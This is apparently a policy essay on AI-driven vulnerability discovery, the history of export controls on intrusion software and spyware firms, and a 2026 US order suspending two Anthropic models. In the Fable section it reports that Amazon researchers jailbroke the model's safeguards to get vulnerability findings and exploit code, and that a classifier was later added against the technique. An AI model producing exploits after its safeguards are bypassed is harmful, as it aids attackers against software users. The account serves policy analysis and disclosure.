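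Volunteer maintainers do much of the work created by other people's searches for vulnerabilities. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the group that handles security reports for many JavaScript projects stopped work from 17 September to 6 October to let its mostly unpaid volunteers rest. No emergency occurred during the break. The group had still published a record 34 vulnerabilities that month.

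Access also varies by country. In June OpenAI listed new agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions, and an existing partnership with Britain. None of these partners is in Africa or Latin America. Defenders there may have nobody looking for flaws in the software that local banks and governments wrote for themselves.

### Money for repairs

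AI companies have begun to pay for some of the security work their models create. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups, then in August followed with the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in Claude credits. TNW (2026) describes three uses for the grants: patching flaws in widely used projects, automating repairs in ways that others can copy, and designing software to prevent whole classes of attack.

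Maintainers are mainly short of people, and the $35 million in credits pays only for computing. The $4 million in cash would pay 20 experienced engineers for one year, assuming $200,000 each. The credits could still save maintainers time if they are used to produce tested patches and filter out bad reports, but if they mostly pay for more scanning, they will add to the backlog. Stenberg would like companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project could hire more developers.

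OpenAI's scheme with Trail of Bits supplies engineers as well as credits, which addresses the shortage better than credits alone would. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to defenders of essential services is much larger, but it covers more than repairs. To judge any of these funds, outsiders would need to know how many hours of maintainers' work the fund paid for or saved.

### Measuring a net gain

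Finding more security flaws doesn't prove that defenders are gaining more than attackers, because attackers may be finding the same ones. It would be better to record when each serious flaw was first reported, when attackers first used it, and when most affected machines had the fix. Regulators may soon have some of these dates, since reporting duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September.

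Researchers could also test whether the supply of old flaws is running out by repeating a search with the same model and budget after maintainers have finished their repairs. If the first search of a program found 50 serious flaws and the second found five, the repairs would have made the program harder to attack with that model. If a newer model then found another 50, the gain would last only until attackers had the newer model too. Researchers could also check the age of the flaws. If most new reports concerned code written in the past month, defenders would probably have fixed a large share of the old flaws.

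The most important figure is how many organisations attackers break into. Insurers and national response teams could publish separate yearly rates for large companies, small firms and hospitals, and say how many of the attacks used flaws that already had a patch. If break-ins fell at companies like Mozilla but rose at small clinics, the models would have helped the defenders best able to protect themselves and left others in more danger.

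## Export controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2025

In 2013 a group of governments agreed to license the export of hacking tools, but their wording could have slowed the repair of software flaws. The United States took more than eight years to put the agreement into effect. Meanwhile, governments began restricting particular spyware companies, an approach that avoided most of the arguments about definitions. A government that wants to license cyber models could copy either approach.

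### The addition to the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should require an export licence. The United States, Russia, Turkey and most of the European Union belong to it, but China does not. Members revise the lists every December, and any member can block a change. The arrangement is not legally binding, so each government has to write the controls into national law.

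Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the 2013 controls to the Arab Spring, when repressive governments used Western software to spy on dissidents. Human rights groups sued a French company that had supplied equipment to the Libyan government, and campaigners pressed Britain to restrict such exports. Britain and France then negotiated the new controls. According to Just Security, the drafters had in mind products such as FinFisher, spyware that its makers sold to secret police.

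The agreement defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective measures, such as a sandbox. It must also do at least one of two things:

- extract data from a computer or network-capable device, or change data on it; or
- change a program's normal path of execution so that it runs instructions from outside.

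Many working exploits fit this definition, and so does the part of a spyware product that runs on the victim's phone. The members controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. A company like Hacking Team would therefore need a licence for the control system it sold to police, but not for the code that ran on a suspect's phone.

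Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*, give the apparent reason for this design. Controlling malicious code directly would have stopped researchers from sending each other samples to study. Anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone could also have counted as an exporter.

### A definition that covered defenders' tools

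Bratus and colleagues argue that the definition confuses a technique with one of its uses. Programmers fix and debug software with Microsoft's Detours library, which intercepts a running program and changes what it does next. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering Windows' normal path of execution. The agreement did not control such products directly, but it could cover the tools used to build them.

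The two-step design also made the rules hard to follow. Access Now, a digital rights group, blamed some of the confusion on keeping the definition separate from the list of controlled items. A researcher could send an exploit to a colleague abroad without a licence, but might need one to send the program that generated it. In 2014 Bratus and colleagues considered automatic exploit generation, which AI models now do, the most promising way to analyse flaws and decide which to fix first. They warned that the controls would cover all the tools involved.

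One proposal would have controlled software designed to send data out of a computer secretly, without the permission of the user or administrator. This would have covered Pegasus spyware without restricting most security research. But it would have missed tools that only lock or destroy files, so it would have done more to protect dissidents from surveillance than to protect hospitals from attacks such as ransomware.

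### The American draft of 2015

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required an export licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau said the controls covered penetration-testing products and unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. It would normally have refused a licence for anything that contained or supported zero-day exploits, and it could have asked applicants for source code.

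The draft threatened coordinated disclosure across borders. An American researcher who privately told a German company how to exploit a flaw in its product might have needed a licence. American export rules generally do not cover published information, so the researcher could have avoided the licence by publishing the details, which attackers could also have read.

Companies also worried about how the controls would affect their foreign staff. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A company in California might therefore have needed a licence before an Indian engineer could work on an exploit with her colleagues. Microsoft's *Pardon the “intrusion”* (2016) asked what would happen if an engineer fixing a vulnerability had to wait several weeks for a licence review.

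The bureau planned to issue broad licences to some kinds of customer and to look favourably on American companies' subsidiaries and many of their foreign business partners. That would have helped large companies more than independent researchers, who would still have had to work out whether they needed to apply. Even Google (2015), which said it had a team of lawyers to help, asked for a simple flowchart showing when a licence was needed.

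The digital rights group EFF argued that the draft went much further than Wassenaar required. Britain's version did not try to control exploits themselves or affect vulnerability reporting. Although Privacy International had campaigned for controls on spyware, it also found, in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, that the draft lacked strong protections for research. The bureau received almost 300 comments, and Commerce withdrew the draft.

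### Rewriting the agreement

Other critics thought the international text itself was too broad, and the American government came to agree. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls. That December, the other members refused even to narrow them.

Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft strategist, and Iain Mulholland joined the talks as technical experts. Moussouris wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that the 2013 wording could have delayed the response to an attack like WannaCry by days or weeks while defenders waited for export paperwork to send controlled software or analysis abroad.

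In December 2017 the members agreed to three main changes:

- They replaced the language about operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower "command and control".
- They exempted technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- They exempted software that only delivers updates authorised by the owner or administrator of the system.

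The changes left the definition of intrusion software the same. Hinck pointed out that they might not help makers of legitimate security tools unrelated to disclosure or incident response.

It is hard to say how much harm the original wording did in countries that had already adopted it. In 2015 HP withdrew from a Pwn2Own phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure about the export rules. But Moussouris wrote that every member except the United States had put the 2013 controls into national law by 2017, and security research in those countries continued. Narrower national rules and lenient officials may have prevented much of the damage the critics expected.

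### The 2021 rule and its exception

The eventual American rule, published in the Federal Register as *Information Security Controls* (2021), took effect in March 2022. It created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which lets companies send controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. Eligibility depends on the destination, the customer and the intended use. The table compares how the rule and the 2015 draft treat exports from the United States.

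| Export | 2015 draft | Rule since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Private explanation of how to exploit a flaw, sent to a foreign software maker so that it can fix it | Licence | No licence |
| Controlled testing tool to a private bank in Germany | Licence, with favourable review for some business partners | No licence |
| Same tool to a privately owned hospital in China | Licence | No licence |
| Same tool to a private security firm in China | Licence | Licence, unless the purpose is vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
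| Same tool to a Chinese government agency | Licence | Licence |

Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies get better treatment because they need to defend themselves. But many Chinese hospitals are public, so an exporter first has to work out whether the customer counts as part of the government. The exporter also can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's authorisation.

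Commerce expected the exception to cover about 95% of shipments in the new categories. It had no direct data on those shipments and extrapolated from other technology exports. The law firm DLA Piper was more sceptical in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), because the exception depends heavily on the facts of each sale.

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost just $2,520, based on 170 extra licence applications a year at about half an hour each. The estimate included only the time needed to submit the applications. It left out legal advice, sales lost while customers waited, and the work of checking customers for sales that turned out not to need a licence.

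The exemption for disclosure depends on purpose, which officials can rarely observe. The rule lets Commerce ask for information about exempt exchanges but adds no routine reporting. Even an honest disclosure can reach an intelligence service. A researcher who tells a Chinese company how to reproduce a flaw in its product may need no American licence, but China's reporting rule obliges the company to report the flaw to a ministry. The exemption still makes sense, because without it the company's customers would go unprotected.

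### Restricting particular companies

In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its rule on tools, the Commerce Department added two Israeli spyware companies to its Entity List: Candiru and NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus. Suppliers needed a licence to send them American goods, software or technology, and Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reported that officials would refuse applications by default. The listing required no new definition of intrusion software and did not affect researchers who had no dealings with the two companies.

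Later American measures restricted spyware purchases and financial dealings as well as exports. In March 2023 President Biden limited American agencies' use of commercial spyware. That July the Commerce Department restricted exports to companies behind Predator, the Intellexa group's rival to Pegasus, and in 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, associates and companies. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports instead based controls on how a buyer might use a surveillance product.

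| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entity listing of NSO and Candiru, November 2021 | Supplies of American goods, software and technology | Their sales to governments, and investment in them |
| EU dual-use regulation, September 2021 | Exports of unlisted surveillance products when the exporter knows, or officials warn, that the buyer may use them for repression | Most sales within the EU |
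| American executive order, March 2023 | Agencies' operational use of commercial spyware that poses security risks or a risk of improper use by foreign governments | Spyware the government makes itself, and products it considers acceptable |
| Treasury sanctions on Intellexa, 2024 | Nearly all dealings with Americans | Business that avoids Americans and the dollar system |

### What the restrictions changed

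These measures can hurt companies that depend on American business. In 2022 L3Harris, the contractor that owned Trenchant, dropped talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. In November 2021 Israel cut the number of countries to which its cyber companies could readily export from 102 to 37, according to press reports. QuaDream, another Israeli spyware company, closed in 2023, soon after researchers exposed its activities. Publicity and fewer permitted customers may both have contributed to the closure, so it can't be attributed to the American measures alone.

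The older control on technology also had some effect on the products it was written for. In 2016 Italy revoked a broad licence it had granted Hacking Team, which had let the company export to many countries without separate approvals. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. A broad definition can therefore still be useful when officials enforce it against the right companies.

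Spyware companies also adapted. Candiru had used at least four other registered names by the time the United States listed it. Some Israeli developers moved to Barcelona, partly for looser rules and partly for lower costs. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps the market's connections among 435 entities in 42 countries, so officials who list a company may also have to trace its network of owners, suppliers and resellers. Officials can also be slow to list a company in the first place. In September 2026, Techdirt reported that American lawmakers were asking the Commerce Department to list Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire company that Reuters had investigated nearly three years earlier.

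Spyware attacks also continued. In October 2026, researchers found Pegasus being used to target prominent critics of Serbia's government (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*). The same month, Apple warned spyware victims in 99 countries (Starks, 2026, *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*). A round of warnings in July 2024 had reached 98. These counts depend on what Apple can detect and don't show how many attacks would have happened without the restrictions, but they give no sign that the market has shrunk.

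Restrictions based on a buyer's country can also miss abuse by friendly governments. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that Polish prosecutors have charged nine people in an investigation of surveillance with NSO's Pegasus spyware. Poland belongs to the EU and NATO, so a licensing officer would have had little reason to treat it as a dangerous customer. Tusk alleged that NSO could see the data its spyware collected, which the company has long denied.

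The United States later eased some of its pressure on spyware companies. In August 2025 its immigration enforcement agency revived a contract with Paragon, a spyware company that an American investment firm had bought in December 2024. American investors took control of NSO in October 2025, while it was still on the Entity List. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. A government can blacklist a company quickly because it doesn't have to negotiate with 40 others, but a later government can reverse the decision just as easily.

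### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get more governments to follow similar rules. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice on how governments should regulate, buy and use commercial hacking tools. Twenty-one countries signed at the start, according to Just Security's *One Step Forward*, and the total has since reached 27.

Guidelines for companies came later, in November 2026. Under them, sellers should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed the guidelines, out of 43 represented at the conference. Companies face no penalties for ignoring them. Any pressure to comply would have to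 come from governments that buy the tools or license their export. Some participants complained that Britain and France were promoting their own spyware industries while trying to restrict other countries' access.

*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that Access Now wanted the guidelines to require kill switches, which would let a seller disable its product after discovering abuse. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can already do this. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center noted that there was no clear way to track how governments were carrying out the code or the guidelines. Until there is, nobody can tell whether signing changes which sales a government approves.

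### How far the rules fit an AI model

The 2021 rule covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate intrusion software, a test that is hard to apply to AI. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack, and the model can do many other kinds of work, so Anthropic could argue that the rule does not apply. The rule more plausibly covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which received extra security training. But Irregular found that model broadly comparable to the general GPT-6 Astra on most tasks. A test based on design could therefore treat two similarly dangerous models differently.

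Officials could instead set a threshold based on what a model can do. They would have to specify the harness used in testing, since it can greatly change a model's score. They would also need to update the threshold often, because an ability that only one model has in April may be widely available by autumn.

Copying the exclusion for published software into a rule for AI would cause a bigger problem, because a company might need a licence to export a closed model whose customers it can monitor, while a developer who published the weights of an equally capable model would not. The existing rule was also written for transfers of software and technical knowledge. Someone who uses a model over the internet doesn't receive a copy, so officials would have to decide whether access counts as an export.

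Exemptions based on purpose should work somewhat better for AI than for ordinary hacking tools, because the seller of a hosted model can watch how customers use it. A licence could require the seller to compare customers' requests with the work those customers described, and officials could inspect the results. Officials could also let sellers share technical findings for repairs and incident response without waiting for approval, as the 2017 changes did.

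Restrictions on named buyers would be the easiest to adapt. A government could give every AI company a list of exploit brokers and their known front companies, and the AI companies could refuse to sell to them without debating what counts as intrusion software. The list would miss new fronts, so AI companies would still need to check buyers themselves. The list would work much better if AI companies in other countries used it too, because a rejected buyer could otherwise get a comparable model from one of them.

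Putting a developer on an export control list is much less effective if the developer gives its model away. The United States put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. The listing made it harder for the company to get American technology, but Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 nineteen months later, and anyone can use the model without buying anything from the company.

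## The American licence order of June 2026 and what followed

In June 2026 the Commerce Department decided to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. It sent the company a letter requiring a licence for two named models, rather than using the rules on intrusion software, which fit AI models badly. Within hours nobody, including Americans, could use either model.

### The executive order of 2 June

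Ten days earlier, President Trump had chosen a much less strict policy. He had been due to sign a broader executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order he signed on 2 June, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

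- ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners; and
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary in practice, because companies that stay out may come under pressure to join once their competitors do. The criteria are also secret, so a developer may not know beforehand whether its model crosses the threshold.

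### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners on Tuesday 9 June. American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release, as CEPA notes. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

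The government learned of Amazon's report, and Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic complained about this that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

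Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Knowing that a customer was an American company would not have been enough, because that company's software might pass on requests from a Canadian contractor. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told customers to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated agent through which a foreign colleague might reach the models. No large company could finish that search in an evening, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

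### What the government feared and what the tests found

The government did not publish its evidence, so the best account of its case comes from Sacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises it. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort.

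Officials were particularly worried about military intelligence users in China and Russia, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds an unconfirmed claim from anonymous sources that officials feared a particular China-linked group might access Mythos through the jailbreak.

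Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It then gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's least capable models. If Anthropic's account is right, barring foreigners from Fable could not have kept these particular results from Chinese intelligence, which could have used Kimi.

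Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, played down the findings somewhat. It described them as benign or minor and did not mention exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June. A cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings still thought Amazon's team had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI", according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

The comparison shows that the jailbreak added nothing on the flaws in Amazon's report, but not what the same technique could do on harder targets, which officials could reasonably have worried about. Testers could have checked this by trying it on flaws that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not described such a test.

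Some critics suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. Two weeks later, however, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests that its concern about such models extended beyond Anthropic's, although this was a request rather than an order.

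### The disputed legal grounds

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

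The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered foreigners from every country, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, so Canadians needed a licence too.

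Lawyers also disputed whether an AI model is controlled technology. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein thinks the model's weights fit this definition best, but the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on the weights alone would therefore mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.

The model's answers might also count, because a working exploit could be information needed to build an attack tool. But the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter also didn't identify any controlled item that the models were needed for.

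The other dispute was whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau had said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export, as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code.

The government could reply that a rival can copy part of a model through distillation. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation with working out a program's source code from its compiled form, which is possible but laborious. The export rules do not treat giving the compiled form to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote use. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered remote use.

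Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter made the government's position look weaker, because it cited a rule about particular countries to justify a worldwide restriction.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the restrictions a week later, which left little for a court to block. The withdrawal didn't settle whether the order was lawful, so Commerce could rely on the same legal theory again.

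### The effect on defenders

On 14 June, 54 security professionals sent an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They asked the government to lift the restrictions and commit to an open, scientific process for judging AI risks, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. They argued that any good coding assistant must be able to recognise insecure code, and that other models on sale could already do so.

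Within two days the letter had more than a hundred signatories, including executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg that the ban gave defenders less time to prepare. She also warned that restrictions on foreigners can split up security teams, since many companies depend on engineers who aren't American citizens.

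The order came at a bad time for foreign defenders. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June had less than three months before attackers could download GLM-5.3. Any foreign member using Mythos 5 lost it for at least 18 days, about a fifth of that period. Defenders could still use older models, so they lost only the newest models' extra ability.

The damage to trust may last longer. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

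Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading civilian GPS signals in 2000, but it could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo. Advanced AI models are much harder to duplicate, because the cost of training the best ones grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Countries that want a backup may turn to Chinese models, as the Stimson Center expected.

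In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the idea that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe and thinks the order may have reflected a real security concern. Americans lost the models too, which supports his view. But a hospital in Lyon that relied on Mythos would have lost it whatever the government's motive.

### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to Reuters' source. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model, but it came back first because Anthropic knew exactly which organisations used it. Fable, which anyone could buy, remained unavailable.

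Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said that in exchange Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list was longer:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards.
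- It will quickly notify officials of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

The company had also trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique. None of these measures separates foreigners from Americans, although the order had restricted only foreigners. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the department's concern about foreign access. Most likely, officials mainly wanted a repair and better access to future models, and used export law because it was the quickest way to put pressure on the company.

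### Review without a licence

OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and described this as a short-term step. It made the model generally available on 9 July. By then, OpenAI, Google and other developers were submitting models for government review, and the White House was urging Meta to join them, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

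In early July officials were still negotiating standards for releasing advanced models (Stan 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, in which it asks developers to share previews of powerful models before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It did not release the document, the measurements it would use or a starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in October, when Conner examined it.

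The secrecy matters because a review before release did not protect Fable in June. A developer deciding whether to cooperate would want to know whether a satisfactory review makes a later shutdown less likely, and whether the information it hands over could be used to justify one. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why any company would volunteer for testing if it expected inaccurate results and drastic action. Companies have kept cooperating, perhaps because they think refusal is riskier after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of who can buy their most advanced systems.

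In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a major AI rule that covers chips, not models. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It regulates remote use through the export of the chips, which avoids the argument about whether access is itself an export. This approach wouldn't work for a model like Fable running on computers in the United States, because no chips leave the country.

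The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's 2025 controls, which the government had never enforced. Those controls included the control list's only entry for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Mayer Brown had suggested in June that Commerce publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which abilities caused concern, but the November rule did not include one.

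### Laws and bills

Several proposals, including the Senate negotiators' September draft, would replace improvised orders with a legal procedure. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

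The June order would almost certainly have failed the test in Anthropic's bill, because weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. But the test might also block an order against a dangerous model. If a jailbreak let thousands of criminals write better exploits, the total damage could be enormous even though officials could not point to one imminent catastrophe.

California and New York have passed their own laws on advanced models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Such reports would not have changed much in June, when the government had Amazon's findings within three days of Fable's release but had no agreed way to judge them.

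The European Union's AI Act does set out a procedure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requiring a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, the Commission can open a structured dialogue and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. Anthropic and the American government reached a similar agreement, but only after the models had been off for more than two weeks.

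### How the government could have avoided the shutdown

The order was a poor response to the jailbreak, whether or not the jailbreak was serious. If it was as minor as it appeared in Anthropic's tests, the government had little reason to restrict anyone. If it turned Fable into a cyber weapon, restricting only foreigners would have left it available to American criminals and to foreign spies using stolen American accounts. A serious jailbreak should be fixed, or the model should be shut down for everyone.

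Officials could have acted just as quickly with a narrower order. Fable already sent blocked security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. On the evening of 12 June, the government could have told Anthropic to send Opus every request that its systems identified as related to cybersecurity, until testers had examined the jailbreak. Security workers and some programmers would have had to use the weaker model for that work for a few days, while everyone else kept using Fable. This would not have stopped a jailbreak that completely hid the subject of a request, so officials would still have needed the power to order a full shutdown.

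The evidence could also have come sooner. Anthropic said on the day of the order that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, so a basic comparison evidently did not take weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could have run Amazon's prompts on several other models over the weekend, then tried the technique on harder targets. The government would have had to give Anthropic the report in writing. That would also have settled part of the dispute over what officials had asked the company to do and whether it refused.

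For Mythos, Commerce could have started with the arrangement it reached on 26 June, a list of approved organisations whose staff could use the model whatever their nationality. It could have removed any customer it distrusted. Allied governments could have checked organisations in their own countries in advance, so that a hospital in Lyon would not have to wait for a US review during an emergency.

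An emergency order also needs an end date. The law could, for example, make an order expire after seven days unless the government gave written reasons that the company could challenge in court. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies. Until it has both, a company that finds a trivial jailbreak in a rival's best product has an incentive to use it to get that product taken off the market.
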